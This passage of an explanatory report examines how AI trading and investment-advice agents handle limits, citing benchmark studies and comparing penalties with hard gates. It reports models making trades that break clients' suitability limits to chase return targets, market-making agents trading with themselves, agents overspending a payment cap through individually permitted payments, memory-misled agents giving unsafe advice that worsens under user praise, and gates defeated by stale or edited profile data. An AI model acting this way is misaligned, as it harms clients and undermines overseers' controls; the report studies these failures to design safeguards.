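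The breaches began suddenly because the target rose in steps. An operator watching for a slow rise in the breach rate would have noticed the problem only after most of the models were regularly breaking the limit. The change might have been slower if the target had risen gradually.

The 62-year-old could easily create the same conflict. Suppose cash pays 3%, shares have an expected return of 8%, and the client asks the agent to earn 6% a year on the $340,000. That would take 60% in shares, but the client can afford to hold only 42%. Keeping to that limit lowers the expected return to 5.1%, so the agent must either break the limit or expect to miss the target.

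Under suitability law, the limit takes priority over the target. If nothing suitable is available, an EU adviser must recommend nothing, and a portfolio manager must not trade. A good adviser would tell the client that 6% is unrealistic at a level of risk they can bear. Most of the models made the forbidden trade instead. Repeating the test with an explicit instruction that the limit outranks the target would show how much of the problem comes from unclear priorities.

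Advisers that only give advice, and have no return target, have done better. In *ShiJianBench*, five language models and three simple rule-based programs advised simulated investors in Chinese funds, using market data from 2021 to 2026. All eight passed the compliance check. The program with fixed suitability and risk-control rules scored slightly higher on investors' outcomes, at 64.9 points, than the three best language models, which each scored 64.1. The language models gave more personal advice, but it didn't produce better results for the investors. The test doesn't show what the same models would do if they had to reach a return target and could place trades themselves.

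### Newer models with a gate

The other models in EconSafeBench were o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. All eight are older than the models in the same-person audit described earlier, so current models may do better.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in a simulated stock market. In one task, the models had to buy a set quantity of shares cheaply, and neither broke a conduct rule. In the other, they acted as market makers, offering to buy and sell at the same time, and sometimes traded with themselves, which can make a market look busier than it is.

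Without a gate, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. When the researchers added a one-sentence reminder about conduct to the prompt, this fell to 2 of 30. Haiku traded with itself in 3 of 240 sessions. For Haiku, the reminder had no detectable benefit and reduced its trading by 2.8 lots, from about 13.

The gate stopped all self-trades for both models because it rejected any order that would have caused one. It also reduced the amount Sonnet traded by about 15%. Most of that reduction probably came from a separate limit on how many price levels the model could use, which accounted for 63 of the gate's 89 rejections. Only 16 rejections prevented self-trades, so a gate with only the self-trade rule would probably have reduced trading less.

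These self-trades look more like oversights than attempts to reach a target. Without the reminder, the prompt described only the task. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether newer models would knowingly break a limit when they can't otherwise reach a target. They do show that a good compliance record may come from the gate instead of the agent. To judge the agent, an examiner would need to see the orders the gate rejected.

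### Limits on a running total

*EAIR* (2026), a study of businesses that use several AI agents together, tested ten models with a $40 cap on total payments in a simulated quarter. An agent could approve payments of up to $20 without asking anyone. Total payments exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those the agents exceeded it through payments that were each permitted. Three $20 payments, for instance, would total $60.

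Pressure to meet performance targets made the overspending only somewhat worse. Payments averaged $62.83 under mild pressure and $71.96 under strong pressure, so the agents typically overspent either way.

Aegis Capital's supervisors missed a similar problem when brokers made many trades that each looked acceptable on its own. A gate can protect the $60,000 only if it counts every order from every agent that can use the account.

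### Penalties and gates in simulation

Two simulations compare penalties with gates. Neither concerns investment advice, but both involve a limit on what an agent can use up over time.

In *Green SARC*, Besanson (2026) simulated an agent with a fixed budget for computing costs. One version used a penalty, so the agent took an action if its value exceeded its cost times a fixed weight. Besanson chose the weight so that spending would match the budget on average, but the agent went over budget in 91.5% of runs. The other version used a gate that compared each action's forecast cost with the money left. It never went over budget and used 99.9% of the money.

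The penalty failed because it did not depend on how much money was left. Suppose the 62-year-old has $100,000 in cash, needs $60,000 of it for the bill, and the agent is considering a series of $10,000 share purchases. The agent expects each to earn $300 and deducts a $200 penalty, so every purchase looks worth making, including the fifth, which would leave only $50,000 for the bill. A gate would allow four purchases and block the fifth.

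The 91.5% figure shouldn't be taken as a typical failure rate for penalties. If average spending equals the budget, about half of the runs should exceed it, unless the runs that stay under do so by much larger amounts. The figure therefore probably depends on details of this simulation. A larger penalty would have caused fewer breaches but left more of the budget unused. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the gate had access to the remaining budget and the penalty did not. An agent given its remaining budget might have done better with a penalty.

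Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, trained an agent to give insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, with a budget of 40 interventions a day. The agent used all 40 when the budget was a hard limit. When the researchers replaced the limit with a small penalty for each intervention, the agent used 82.6 on average and kept the patient's blood sugar in the target range 96.7% of the time, up from 91.0%.

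This is weak evidence on how well penalties enforce limits. The agent with the penalty couldn't see the budget, and the researchers say the agent broke no limit because it no longer had one. They also tried only one penalty size in this comparison, with one simulated patient and one training run. A larger penalty might have brought the number down to 40, though finding the right size would have taken trial and error.

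Penalties may also make an agent too cautious. Two other methods in the paper penalized interventions during the agent's training. They averaged 31 and 27 interventions but kept blood sugar in range only about 12% of the time. Mguni and colleagues attribute this mostly to the training algorithms, so the penalty may not be the cause.

An agent that gives investment advice, like the agents in these tests, must keep track of how much of a limit it has left. The failure rates don't apply to investment advice, because they depend on the costs, rewards and penalties in each simulation. The insulin result also shows that a limit can have real drawbacks.

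A gate can also leave a task half done. Besanson tested the gate on records of real requests to AI models, with half the budget the requests would normally have needed. It never overspent, but it allowed only 36% of the actions, and only 14% of the tasks were completed. An investment agent with a yearly trading limit could use it up on minor adjustments and then be unable to sell shares to pay the bill. The developer would have to reserve part of the limit for such sales or exempt them.

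The cash rule is in one way easier to enforce than a computing budget, because a brokerage can usually cap the cost of a share purchase by setting a maximum price. The gate in Besanson's simulation had to forecast how much of the budget each action would use. On real conversations, a simple version designed to underestimate this amount at most 5% of the time did so about 8% of the time.

### Outdated facts in an agent's memory

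An agent can obey every limit in its records and still give bad advice if the records are out of date. This matters more as agents remember clients from one conversation to the next.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models whose memories mixed correct and misleading entries. The questions covered seven fields, including health, privacy and finance. In one finance example, a client who has just returned to work after having a baby asks whether to keep investing $650 a month. The agent says yes because that was the original plan, without asking whether the client's pay or childcare costs have changed.

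In another example, a client who has held on to investments through earlier falls asks about a fund that aims for three times the daily return of the American share market. The agent treats the client's history as a reason to buy the fund. That history is evidence of risk tolerance, but it doesn't show how much the client can afford to lose now. An agent could make the same mistake with the 62-year-old by relying on twenty years of calm investing and overlooking that retirement is only three years away.

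Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 67% of the questions in the first round with the misleading memory, compared with 27% without any memory. A general instruction to be careful reduced the rate to 46%. When the model also had tools to search the web and correct its memory, the rate fell to 19%. GPT-5's rate fell similarly, from 49% with the memory alone to 29% with the instruction and 16% with the tools.

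These results cover all seven fields, and only about 15 of the 108 questions are about finance. The researchers designed the memories to mislead, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary old records cause bad advice. Newer models may be better at noticing a doubtful entry.

The correction tools would help less with a client's private circumstances. A web search can show that a claim about a fund is wrong, but not that the 62-year-old's bill has risen to $80,000. The agent would have to ask the client or see a document such as an updated invoice.

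Feedback can make the problem worse. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticized cautious answers, GPT-5's rate of unsafe answers rose from 49% in the first round to 78% in the third. It still rose from 16% to 46% with the correction tools. Real clients might innocently give similar feedback, for example by thanking an agent for a risky trade that happened to make money.

### When a gate has nothing reliable to check

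If the 62-year-old's bill has risen to $80,000 but the profile still lists $60,000, the gate will approve a purchase that leaves the client $20,000 short, and the log will record that the account passed the check. Enforcing the $60,000 figure more strictly wouldn't help, because the figure is wrong.

Besanson tested a similar weakness with actions that were declared as using a cheap AI model but used an expensive one. The gate approved them all, and the real cost was five times the approved amount. A later audit could detect the difference by comparing forecast and actual costs, which would help the operator correct future forecasts. But a client who has already missed a bill may not be able to undo the damage.

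An agent that can edit the client's profile can also weaken the gate by accident. If the client writes "I might pay the bill from my pension", the agent could summarize this as "bill covered by pension". That mistake would remove the limit, and a gate that relied on the summary would release the $60,000.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) recommends loss limits that the model's output cannot override. The checks that trigger them should use data from the broker or exchange, not sources the model has interpreted, which may contain false information planted by an attacker. This would work well for the cash balance and share prices. But the broker's data won't include a bill that the client has mentioned only in conversation, so the checks also need a dated figure that the client has confirmed.

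Some limits can't be computed until someone supplies a missing fact. For example, if nobody has asked how much the client can afford to lose, the gate has no 42% cap on shares to enforce. "Avoid excessive trading" has a similar problem, because no single turnover rate separates reasonable from harmful trading.

If a client's profile has no entry for upcoming bills, a program might wrongly read the blank as $0 and approve every purchase. It should treat the amount as unknown and block purchases that depend on it, as the EU rule against advising without necessary information would require. The agent would then have to ask the client whether any large bills are due.
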